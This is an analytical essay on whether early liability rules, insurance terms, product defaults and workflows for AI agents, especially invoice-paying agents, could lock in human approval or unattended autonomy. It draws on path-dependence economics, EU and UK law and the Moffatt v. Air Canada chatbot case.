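# Could early rules and defaults for AI agents lock in human supervision or full autonomy?

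## What would it mean to lock in human supervision or full autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, rather than only answering questions. Firms use agents to write code, sort fraud alerts and, increasingly, handle money. Whoever uses an agent has to decide whether a person approves each action, watches while the agent acts, or leaves it alone. Companies, lawmakers, insurers and software makers are making that choice now, in contracts, statutes and product settings. Some of their decisions will be easy to revise, but others may not be, and people could then be stuck with supervision or autonomy after the other had become the better choice.

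### One invoice, three ways

Suppose a supplier emails a firm an invoice for $8,400. The firm's AI agent reads the PDF, finds the supplier in the firm's records, compares the amount with the purchase order, picks an account to charge and prepares the payment, all before anything leaves the firm.

In one version, a clerk compares the prepared payment on her screen with the order, and the money moves only after she clicks "approve". This is usually called human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action or decision before it takes effect. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that stops even earlier. It turns emailed invoices into drafts in Microsoft's accounting software, and it never posts an invoice or adds a new supplier until a person agrees.

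In another version, the agent releases payments by itself while the clerk watches the queue and can stop any of them, which makes her a human on the loop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, restricts this role to reversible actions with limited consequences. That restriction matters for payments because *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classes the release of funds as irreversible, and a trade that someone can still cancel as partly reversible. A clerk who first sees a payment as it settles can't stop it, but if the firm queues payments at noon and releases them at five, she has five hours to review and stop them.

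In the last version, the agent pays and nobody reviews the payment until the books close at the end of the month, if then. Software limits usually remain. In the most autonomous tier that Hsu and colleagues describe, nobody approves actions as they happen, but the software blocks any outside preset bounds. Their example is a card-fraud system that accepts or declines a purchase within milliseconds.

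The two versions with the clerk are supervised arrangements, in which a person approves or can stop the agent's consequential actions. The version without her is an autonomous arrangement, in which consequential actions take effect without a person checking them as they happen. Other papers draw finer distinctions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. That arrangement is autonomous because the person never sees individual payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ends its scale with an "observer" who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. This case is borderline because the observer is on the loop if somebody reads the log as it fills, but the arrangement is autonomous if nobody is watching, even though the switch exists.

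### When approval is only a click

The clerk may see two hundred invoices a day, nearly all of them correct. Research on automation, reviewed by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggests that the clerk will develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many routine requests for approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. They also argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills a reviewer needs. The result is nominal oversight, where a person is formally responsible for approval but does not check well enough to catch errors.

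Hsu and colleagues place a deployment in their human-approval tier only if reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the approval log contains only reflexive clicks, the deployment moves up to the next tier of autonomy, whatever its settings. They suggest checking reviewers by slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They add that a well-built autonomous deployment, with tested behaviour for when things go wrong, may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable human fallback. This is a tentative judgment about design, but it is a reason not to assume that the supervised version is always the more cautious one.

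A real deployment is harder to label than the invoice story. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the procurement software company Coupa assembled 14 payment batches in its first five weeks in production, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A person or a separate system still had to approve the release. A person approving a batch would approve about 170 payments at once, and if a separate system did it, there may have been no person involved at all. Coupa's *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI* describes the same batches as run "autonomously". Both descriptions are fair. Whether the arrangement was supervised depends on what the approvers did with each batch, which the totals don't show.

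### A choice made task by task

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task, tool and policy. Ramp, for example, sells bill-payment software that customers can set to turn drafts into bills automatically, but a draft waits for a person if the supplier has little history, the bill may be a duplicate, or the customer has excluded that supplier. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases for AP Automation in 2026* reports that many organisations already have invoices read and recorded unattended, while agents pass ambiguous cases to people. So a single accounts department can let agents read invoices unattended and still supervise payments.

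The EU AI Act calls whoever develops an AI system the provider and whoever uses it in their own work the deployer. Providers decide which settings exist and which one is the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Deployers decide what to do with those settings, so Hsu and colleagues assign their tiers to the deployment rather than accept a vendor's label. Lock-in therefore has to be assessed task by task. In the same company, supervision could become stuck in bank transfers while code review becomes fully autonomous, and we could infer little about one outcome from the other.

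### Three tests for lock-in

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on earlier choices, and not only on present costs and benefits. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson carried it over from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and most of the world's railways still use it although engineers have usually preferred something broader. Lock-in is a narrower idea. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, gloss it as being locked in to something bad, or locked out of something better. For AI agents it comes down to three tests, all of which an arrangement has to meet:

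1. The arrangement persists, even after the conditions that first recommended it have changed.
2. A better alternative exists, and it is feasible with the technology and institutions people actually have.
3. What stops the change is the cost of changing, or the cost of moving alone while others stay put.

Invented figures can illustrate the cost test. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 a year on clerks who approve invoices, and a well-tested autonomous system would cost $20,000 a year, including its mistakes. If rebuilding the payment system costs $80,000, the firm recovers the money in two years and has good reason to switch. If rebuilding costs $1 million, the firm keeps the clerks, and supervision is locked in. Autonomy can be locked in the same way. Suppose another firm automated its approvals years ago and now loses $150,000 a year to forged invoices. Bringing back clerks would reduce its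 total yearly cost to $60,000, including their pay. But the firm has let its clerks go and arranged its other systems around instant payment, so going back would cost $1 million.

The $1 million is a switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost skill involved in moving from one arrangement to the other. Part of it comes from how developers build applications. Cheng and Cheng (2026) observe in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that developers typically write human approval steps into each application separately, so an organisation that wants more or less autonomy has to find and change them one at a time.

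Even if rebuilding is cheap, a firm may not benefit from switching alone. Its bank and auditor might accept only payments approved by a named person, in which case the firm gains nothing by removing that approval until they switch too. A firm that wants to bring back human approval could face the same problem if every counterparty's software expects an answer within seconds. Puffert explains that a railway line that changed its gauge while its neighbours kept theirs similarly lost its connections.

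Economists disagree about how much lock-in counts as error. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations. An early choice can have lasting effects and still be as good as any other. It can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. Or people can pass up an improvement that was known and worth its cost. They consider only the last a market failure. On their view, the firm facing a $1 million rebuild makes no mistake by staying, because the cost of leaving counts like any other cost. Puffert notes that Brian Arthur and Paul David, who developed the idea, use "lock-in" for stable outcomes that may be impossible to remedy.

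The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests, at least for decisions that are still open. Once switching would cost $1 million, the firm is right to stay. But when it was designing the payment system, it might have been able to keep both options for a small extra sum. If it could see that at the time, the avoidable loss came from not doing so. On either view, it is still a failure when everyone would gain by moving together but nobody moves first. Formal models show how an inferior arrangement can become dominant in the first place. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts one of them, Arthur's, to the choice between delegating work to AI and checking it.

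### What fails the tests

Many arrangements last because they are still the best available, not because they are locked in. A firm that has a person confirm every change to a supplier's bank details may keep doing so for decades, since one successful fraud can cost more than years of phone calls. Card-fraud systems will probably keep deciding on their own, because no person can answer in milliseconds.

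Law can make it harder to judge whether an arrangement is locked in. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, includes a defence case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. This rules out a human merely on the loop, whatever the technology can do. The law is a clear and durable barrier, but whether it amounts to lock-in depends on whether more autonomy would be better there, and the barrier's existence doesn't settle that.

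Arrangements that are changing quickly are not persistent enough to count as locked in. The practitioners in those interviews agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, described removing the human step by step as confidence grows. Coding has moved faster. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes a shift in June 2026 from prompting a coding agent at every step to writing "loops", reusable specifications that tell the agent when to start, how to check its work and when to stop. Of fifty loops in a public library, 35 relied mainly on automatic tests or rules, 11 on another model's judgment and one on a human checkpoint. A library of reusable loops will tend to attract the kind that run unattended, so the count is weak evidence about coding in general. It does show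 that practitioners have left step-by-step supervision without much difficulty. It doesn't show whether they could return to it as easily, and a practice that is changing quickly today may still become hard to change once it settles.

### The other meaning of "lock-in"

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much larger. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and suggested that once formed it "might be perpetually stable". He did not call this lock-in, but later writers on lock-in build on the idea. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is concerned with effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He finds "lock-in" an awkward term, partly because it suggests a state nobody can leave, when a ruling group might be able to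 change course but never want to. The best definition he knows, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is that a feature of the world is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

The two senses of lock-in differ in more than duration. In the long-run sense, a good constitution that people gladly keep for ten thousand years is locked in, even with no better alternative and no switching costs. It is not locked in in the economic sense, though fifteen years of pointless invoice approvals could be. *What is Lock-In?*, which surveys the long-run definitions, accordingly lists the economists' standard case, the QWERTY keyboard, among related concepts. Whether early rules for AI agents will stick is a question about economic lock-in, and a decade or two is long enough for it to matter. The two senses are connected by MacAskill's leading mechanism for long-run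 lock-in, an artificial general intelligence that enforces a constitution indefinitely. That would be an autonomous arrangement for about the most consequential task there is, far removed from an agent that pays invoices.

### Five ways an early choice could stick

Each of five mechanisms could hold either arrangement in place.

Liability rules favour supervision if a person's approval protects the firm in court when an agent does damage, and autonomy if the firm owes the same sum whether or not anyone approved. Insurance terms push towards supervision if they cover only human-approved payments, and towards autonomy if they include a discount for tested software limits. Legal mandates for human oversight, such as the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, appear to favour supervision, but agents may still be autonomous in practice if firms can comply with a reflexive click. Defaults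 in products and in agent protocols, the shared formats through which agents exchange requests, favour supervision when the software drafts and then waits, as Microsoft's does. They favour autonomy when a protocol has no place for a person's answer, a gap that Cheng and Cheng propose to fill. Workflows are also expensive to rebuild, which protects whichever arrangement came first. Approval steps scattered through dozens of programs are hard to remove, while a finance department with nobody left who can recognise a forged invoice has to keep trusting the agent.

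## How can an early choice outlast a better alternative?

An arrangement can survive a better rival if it becomes more valuable as more people use it, a property economists call increasing returns. The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard account of its effects in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He found that when technologies improve as they gain users, chance events early on can commit an economy to one that isn't the most efficient. Even someone with full knowledge of supply and demand can't predict which technology will win, and ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to dislodge the winner. The argument requires only that people choose between two ways of doing something, so it also covers the choice between supervised and autonomous agents.

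### Gains that grow with adoption

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road they drive on. At first people drive on both sides, but once one side gets ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might have determined which side that was.

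Arthur's formal model adds people with preferences. Half prefer one technology and half prefer the other, they choose one after another in random order, and each choice makes the chosen technology more attractive to everyone who comes later. Applied to agents, suppose cautious firms value supervision 10 points above autonomy, firms in a hurry value autonomy 10 points above supervision, and each adoption adds one point to the value of the arrangement adopted. At first, every firm chooses the arrangement it prefers. But once autonomy is more than 10 firms ahead, even a cautious firm gains more by joining the majority, so every later firm picks autonomy. Likewise, if a run of cautious firms puts supervision more than 10 firms ahead, every later firm picks supervision. Until then, each new firm moves the lead by one in a random direction, and Arthur shows that the lead is certain to cross one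 of the two thresholds eventually. With these figures, each arrangement wins half the time.

Arthur thought that real cases usually follow a simpler course. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. The same could easily happen with AI agents. Firms that now require human approval because agents make mistakes may have organised their departments around approval by the time such mistakes are rare. Likewise, firms that let agents pay without supervision while fraud is rare may have built their operations around instant payment by the time criminals learn to fool the agents.

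Ways of working, like machines, can show increasing returns. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, points to shared expectations, which let people coordinate without central direction, and to an organisation's information channels and codes, which resemble long-lived equipment. An approval chain is one such code. Everyone in the firm knows whose signature releases a payment and what it means when that person withholds it, and a newcomer takes months to learn this. An autonomous firm has its own codes, such as the thresholds at which software stops a payment and the error messages that engineers have learned to take seriously.

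Four sources of gain seem most relevant to agents, and each could favour either arrangement.

| What grows with use | If most firms supervise | If most firms run agents unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible systems | Partners' software waits for a named approver and tolerates a day's delay | Partners' software expects an answer within seconds |
| Trained staff | Clerks and auditors know how to review an agent's proposals | Engineers know how to set limits and spot a faulty agent |
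| Legal precedent | Courts have ruled on what a person's approval is worth | Courts have ruled on which software limits amount to reasonable care |
| Claims data | Insurers can price the losses that get past a reviewer | Insurers can price the losses that get past software limits |

A technology can also become less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur notes that a popular technology can raise the price of what it depends on, as hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. Competent human reviewers could become scarce in the same way if every firm needed them. Autonomy might suffer too, since a criminal who learns to deceive the most common kind of agent can use the trick on every firm that runs it. In Arthur's model, two technologies with diminishing returns share the market, and neither locks the other out.

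### A firm that stays put

An invented example shows how the gains from adoption can keep a firm from switching. The figures are in thousands of dollars over the same five years. Supervised operation is worth 100 to a firm and autonomous operation 115. Either is worth another 0.5 for every percentage point of the firm's trading partners that operate the same way. Switching from one to the other costs 10.

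At the moment 30% of the partners are autonomous and 70% are supervised. A supervised firm gets 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 135. If it switched, it would get 115 + 0.5 × 30 = 130, or 120 after paying for the change, so it stays where it is. Let *a* be the percentage of partners who are autonomous. The firm gains from switching only when

115 + 0.5*a* − 10 > 100 + 0.5(100 − *a*),

which means when *a* is above 45. Yet if every firm moved, each would get 165 instead of the 150 it gets when all of them supervise. Even after the cost of switching, each would be 5 better off.

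The autonomous firms in this market have no reason to move either. Each gets 130, and would get only 125 by returning to supervision, which brings 135 less the 10 for switching. Whenever the autonomous share is between 25% and 45%, no firm moves in either direction. If switching were free, this stable range would disappear, and the market would move towards full supervision below 35% and full autonomy above it. Switching costs therefore tend to preserve the existing mixture, while the gains from matching one's partners push all firms towards the same arrangement.

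Autonomy can be locked in the same way. Say agents turn out to be easier to deceive than people had thought, so that supervision is worth 115 and autonomy 100, but 70% of the partners are already autonomous. An autonomous firm then gets 135 by staying autonomous and 120 by returning to supervision. It stays autonomous for the same reason the supervised firm stayed supervised, even though supervision would be better for everyone.

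This result depends heavily on the 0.5 assigned to each point. If each point were worth 0.04, a supervised firm with no autonomous partners would get 104 by staying and 105 by switching, so it would switch. The true figure may be about that low for many tasks. A supplier who receives $8,400 on time has little reason to care whether a clerk approved the payment. The figure is probably higher where one firm's agents negotiate with another's, or where a bank or auditor refuses a procedure it doesn't recognise. Even at 0.5, a firm in the original example would switch alone if autonomy were worth more than 160.

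### When delegation lowers quality

In that example autonomy is worth 115 however many firms adopt it. Angjelin Hila drops this assumption in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, which deals mainly with people who use chatbots for their work. Hila sorts them into five strategies, from the one that demands most thought to the one that demands least:

- Reflective augmentation: the user treats the AI's output as something to argue with, and adopts a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it.
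- Collaborative synthesis: the user supplies goals and constraints and reworks the AI's drafts over several rounds.
- Supervisory verification: the AI produces a result and the user audits it before using it.
- Selective offloading: the user hands over low-stakes tasks and checks the ones where an error would hurt.
- Instrumental delegation: the user accepts the output unless an error becomes obvious.

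A clerk who compares each payment with its purchase order practises supervisory verification, while one who clicks "approve" by reflex practises instrumental delegation, regardless of her official duties. Hila expects people to switch strategies as their trust rises, they notice errors and checking becomes a burden. People who mainly want to produce a lot tend to settle on delegation, because fluent answers make errors hard to see.

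Hila then considers only two kinds of user. Careful users verify when the task requires it, and delegating users prioritize speed. A user does best by delegating while others are careful, second best when everyone is careful, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by being careful while others delegate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each user gains by delegating whatever the others do, but if everyone delegates, they are all worse off than if everyone were careful.

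The formula behind this extends Arthur's:

U = P(n)/C + rn

Here U is what delegating is worth to one user, and n is the number of people who delegate. P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from working as others do. Arthur's technologies improve with use, but in Hila's formula P falls as n rises, because uncaught errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results. Hila's text, unlike the formula, allows quality to rise at first, up to some threshold.

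Hila gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the trap. Suppose careful work has a quality of 100 and takes 4 units of effort, delegation takes 2, r is 0.1 per percentage point, and the same formula applies to careful users. If everyone is careful, each gets 100/4 + 10 = 35. The first person to delegate gets results of quality 90 and does better by delegating, with 90/2 = 45. As others follow, the quality of delegated work falls, reaching 40 when everyone delegates, and each then gets 40/2 + 10 = 30. Anyone who returned to careful work alone would get 100/4 = 25, so nobody does, although everyone was better off at 35.

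This trap needs a different remedy from the trap that held the supervised firm. Firms like that one need only a reliable way to move together, because once they have all moved, none wants to leave. If careful users agreed to return together, they would be back at 35, but the first to break the agreement would again get 45. Only a rule with penalties, or a norm that people are willing to enforce on each other, would keep them at 35.

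Hila describes three states in which a population could settle. In delegation lock-in, careful users stop checking because they can't match everyone else's output. Hila thinks this state could break down if errors pile up and nobody can tell good work from bad. In stratified assurance, a lasting minority keeps verifying, supported by the norms of the people around them. In high-integrity provenance, organisations require audits and disclosure of where results came from, which changes each person's incentives.

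Hila's model is theoretical and includes no data. Its more pessimistic results assume that quality falls with adoption, which may be wrong for agents. Developers learn from failures, so an agent that thousands of firms use could become more reliable, and widespread delegation would then be the better outcome. The assumption could also hold for human review. If every firm has to approve everything its agents do, each reviewer faces a longer queue and catches fewer errors. Firms could then keep paying for approvals that do little, with none willing to stop alone because partners expect a signature. Hila treats institutional rules as a cure for bad equilibria, but a rule requiring approval could also create one.

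### Learning mostly about the choice already made

All these calculations assume that people know what each arrangement is worth. A real firm has to find out, and its records mostly cover the arrangement it already uses. A firm whose clerks review payments learns how long reviews take and how often clerks reject a payment, while a firm with unattended agents learns about the losses it notices.

The supervised firm has an advantage because its log contains every payment the agent proposed, so it can estimate what would have gone wrong without the clerk. That estimate is only as good as the clerk's checking, because if the clerk approves payments reflexively, the agent will look almost perfect. The firm also can't learn from the log what fraudsters would try if they knew nobody was checking. The autonomous firm can ask a person to recheck a sample of past payments, but otherwise a forged invoice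 that nobody questions stays in its books as an ordinary expense.

This kind of ignorance can perpetuate itself. Suppose clerks cost a firm $60,000 a year, and the firm thinks autonomous payment, including its mistakes, is equally likely to cost $20,000 or $120,000. The average is $70,000, so a manager who looks one year ahead never tries it. But a trial year costs only $10,000 more on average, and half the time it uncovers a saving of $40,000 in every later year. If the firm can easily go back, a manager who looks even two years ahead should run the trial. Even then, one unlucky large fraud could end the trial, and the firm would stop collecting the evidence that might have corrected its impression. A firm that already uses autonomous payment faces the same problem when deciding whether to hire reviewers.

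Even a regulator that plans for the long term may not prevent an inferior technology from taking over. Robin Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, models a central authority that chooses which of several technologies to use in each period, where each technology improves with use. The authority does better on average than a free market because it considers the whole sequence of choices. But one technology still takes over eventually, and it isn't guaranteed to be the best one. Cowan's simulations suggest that stronger learning effects make the takeover come sooner and make an inferior winner more likely.

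Light-water reactors dominate the world market for nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan writes that other designs are considered better, and he attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development. The field narrowed quickly, according to Cowan and Foray's *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning* (1995). Delegates at a 1955 conference in Geneva discussed about 100 types of reactor, and three years later about 12 remained. The US Navy considered two designs for its submarines, tried each once, and then developed only one of them intensively for a decade.

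Cowan and Foray describe two kinds of learning. Learning from diversity comes from trying many options, and learning from standardisation comes from concentrating on one and perfecting it. Standardising too early can spread an inferior technology. Standardising late also has drawbacks, because some users will have invested in options that don't survive. An industry that settles on either human approval or unattended agents after trying little else risks spreading an inferior approach. An industry that never settles loses the benefits of shared training and compatible systems.

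Lock-in may be less severe for agents than for reactors. Cowan and Foray argued in 1995 that computer simulation was making it affordable to keep alternatives open for longer. A firm can run last year's invoices through an unattended agent without moving any money, which is far cheaper than building a second reactor. This test works best when next year's invoices resemble last year's, and is weakest against fraudsters who adapt.

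### How often is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that lock-in causes much avoidable harm. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, a choice, such as which side to part one's hair on, lasts but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice for reasons nobody could have foreseen. In the third, people pass up a known improvement that was worth making.

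They argue that the third degree requires an unusual distribution of knowledge. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so everyone adopts A, although B would serve them better if many people adopted it. If adopters know this and expect many others to join them, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, the choice of A is bad luck. The choice is an avoidable mistake only if somebody knows that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge, while the adopters see little beyond their own immediate payoff.

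The person who profits is often an owner. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine two towns competing for firms that benefit from being near each other. The landowner in the better town can subsidise the first arrivals and recover the money in rent from later ones. In the payment example, a firm that moves to autonomy alone gets 105 instead of 150. A payments company that expects to earn fees from autonomous traffic could likewise promise to make up the missing 45. It would owe nothing if the promise persuaded everyone to move.

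Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the video recorder, where an early lead didn't save the format that people liked less. Some economists had suggested that VHS beat Sony's Betamax despite being worse. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that picture quality was about equal and that buyers wanted longer recordings. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but RCA introduced a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

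The history is good evidence that an early lead can be fragile, but weaker evidence about what happens later, because in 1977 most buyers were choosing their first recorder and had nothing to replace. Many firms are in that position with agents now, which suggests that the current mix of supervision and autonomy can still change easily. The owner's incentive also has limits, because nobody owns a court precedent or a statute, and a legislator who repeals an outdated rule doesn't collect a share of the savings. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's point that parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it hard to change. By their reasoning, avoidable lock-in is more plausible when law holds an arrangement in place than when a product does.

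Much of the worry about agents is that one arrangement will persist even if the other later proves better. Most such cases are second-degree path dependence, because people could not have known at the time of the choice that the other arrangement was better. Suppose that in 2026 supervision is worth 100 and everyone has good reason to think autonomous operation is worth 85, so firms choose supervision. If experience shows in 2032 that autonomous operation is worth 115, those firms will regret their choice, even though it was a good one given what they knew.

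The firms could still be at fault for what they do in 2032. With the new figures, each firm would gain 5 if they all switched together. If they could coordinate for less than 5 per firm but don't, the regret has become an avoidable mistake, which is the third degree. If coordinating would cost more than 5 per firm, not switching is correct on Liebowitz and Margolis's view, as it was for the firm facing a $1 million rebuild.

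### Change is easiest when least is known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Firms face this dilemma with agents because they learn about an arrangement mainly by using it, and using it also makes it harder to abandon.

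In Arthur's model, a small subsidy can affect which technology wins while neither has a decisive lead. Once one does, a small subsidy has no effect because the gap widens with each adoption. A large subsidy can close the gap, but then everyone switches to the other technology and the formerly dominant one disappears. A government that wanted a lasting balance between supervised and autonomous agents would therefore find it hard to maintain one by subsidy once returns to adoption were strongly increasing.

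The dilemma is less severe for tasks that are easy to test, such as reading invoices, than for tasks where the important evidence comes from rare disasters. A bank might process payments without human supervision for years before it encountered the kind of fraud that a person would have stopped. Its good record until then would be evidence about ordinary errors but not much evidence about that fraud.

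Acting early can also be risky. A regulator who requires human approval now, while there is little evidence, makes an early choice that can decide the outcome, and so does one who allows agents to run unattended. In Cowan's model, even a central authority with complete control and a long view could end up with the wrong technology.

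## Do liability rules reward keeping a person in charge?

Liability rules determine who pays when somebody is hurt or loses money. They can push firms towards supervision or autonomy even if the legislators and judges who made them had no view on which was better, because a firm that wants to keep its costs down will choose whichever leaves it with less to pay.

### Three rules and one firm

Suppose a company uses an agent to make 100,000 payments a year for its customers. The agent sends 100 of them to the wrong account, and each mistake costs a customer $2,000, for a total of $200,000. The company could let the agent run unattended, pay $60,000 for a reflexive reviewer who approves payments without checking them and catches 2% of the mistakes, or pay $90,000 for a careful reviewer who has time to look into odd payments and catches 60%.

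Whether a company keeps a person in charge depends on how much of the loss it has to bear. Under one possible rule, human sign-off is a defence. Suppose a company that can show a person approved the decision usually persuades the court that it took reasonable care, so its customers recover only 20% of their losses, while a company without an approver pays everything. Under a second rule, the deployer pays in full whether a person or the agent decided. Under a third, the deployer pays if its own employee approved the decision, and the agent's developer pays if no human was in charge.

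| Yearly cost | No reviewer | Reflexive reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone together | $200,000 | $256,000 | $170,000 |
| To the company, if sign-off is a defence | $200,000 | $99,200 | $106,000 |
| To the company, if the deployer always pays | $200,000 | $256,000 | $170,000 |
| To the company, if the developer pays for unattended agents | $0 | $256,000 | $170,000 |

If sign-off is a defence, the company hires the reflexive reviewer. She prevents two mistakes worth $4,000, but her approvals shift about $157,000 of losses from the company to its customers. She could also keep her job long after the agent had improved. If the agent's mistakes cost only $120,000 a year, having no reviewer would be cheapest overall. But the company would pay $83,520 with her and $120,000 without her, so it would keep her.

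If the developer pays for losses caused by unattended agents, the company gives up even the careful reviewer, and has no reason to bring her back if criminals learn to fool the agent and losses triple. The developer may correct this by charging more for unattended use. An extra $200,000 would make the careful reviewer the company's cheapest choice again, but to set that price the developer would have to know what each customer's mistakes cost. The rule's one clear advantage is that it gives the developer, who can fix the agent for everybody, a strong reason to do so.

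Only the rule that always charges the deployer makes the company's costs match the combined costs to everyone. Under that rule, the company hires the careful reviewer now and drops her once losses fall below $150,000. This assumes that the company can pay, that customers can prove their claims, and that the company bears the cost, either directly or through the price and exclusions of its insurance.

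### Product liability in the EU

European law has just moved towards making developers pay, whether or not a person is in charge. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

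Having a person approve an agent's actions does little to protect the provider from liability under these rules. Article 13 bars courts from reducing the provider's liability because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble also treats it as foreseeable that someone using machinery will lose concentration. The same is true of a reviewer on her two-hundredth approval of the day, so an agent that is safe only while she pays attention may be a defective product. This is an inference, since no court has yet applied the text to an agent.

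Two other provisions could favour supervision. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Those requirements probably include Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, for the systems it covers. And anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. A modification can count as substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also raises the risk. A deployer that removes a built-in approval step might meet both conditions, but one that only switches on an unattended mode offered by the provider probably wouldn't.

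The directive doesn't cover the misdirected payments in the example because it doesn't compensate purely financial losses. It compensates only natural persons, for injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work. A provider could therefore be liable under the directive if its agent erased somebody's family photographs.

The European Commission had proposed a second directive for fault-based claims, which victims would normally bring against a deployer. The directive would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.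 The Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree and withdrew it. The notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Each country's own law therefore still largely determines whether having a human reviewer is enough to show that a deployer took reasonable care.

### Companies that blame the machine

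If a company could escape liability by arguing that its AI acted independently, it would have a strong reason to leave the AI unattended. Air Canada came close to making that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about a chatbot that answered questions and was not an agent in the full sense. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline denied liability for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

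The ruling resembles the rule that always holds the deployer liable, but Moffatt won on negligence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Under this reasoning, a company can't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, but it could cite regular staff checks of the chatbot's answers as evidence of reasonable care.

California has done much the same by statute. Under AB 316, codified in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It doesn't make anyone liable without fault, so a company can still argue that it was careful by pointing to its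 human reviewer, its tested software limits, or both. AB 316 removes a legal advantage that autonomy might have had, but it doesn't settle which precaution a jury will find more convincing.

### A person who doesn't have to watch

Self-driving cars offer the clearest example of the developer taking over responsibility. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person in an authorised vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. While the self-driving feature is on, that person commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is responsible for its driving instead.

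The immunity concerns criminal law, but the person remains responsible for matters such as unpaid tolls. They also generally become answerable for the driving again once the vehicle has signalled them to take over and a transition period has ended. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes insurers responsible for compensating accident victims.

On its own, a rule like this would push carmakers' customers towards autonomy whether or not it was safe, as in the bill-payment example. In Britain, however, a minister must first authorise the vehicle, and the draft safety principles announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) require it to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Liability therefore shifts only after an official has judged the technology good enough.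 There is no comparable test for an agent that pays bills.

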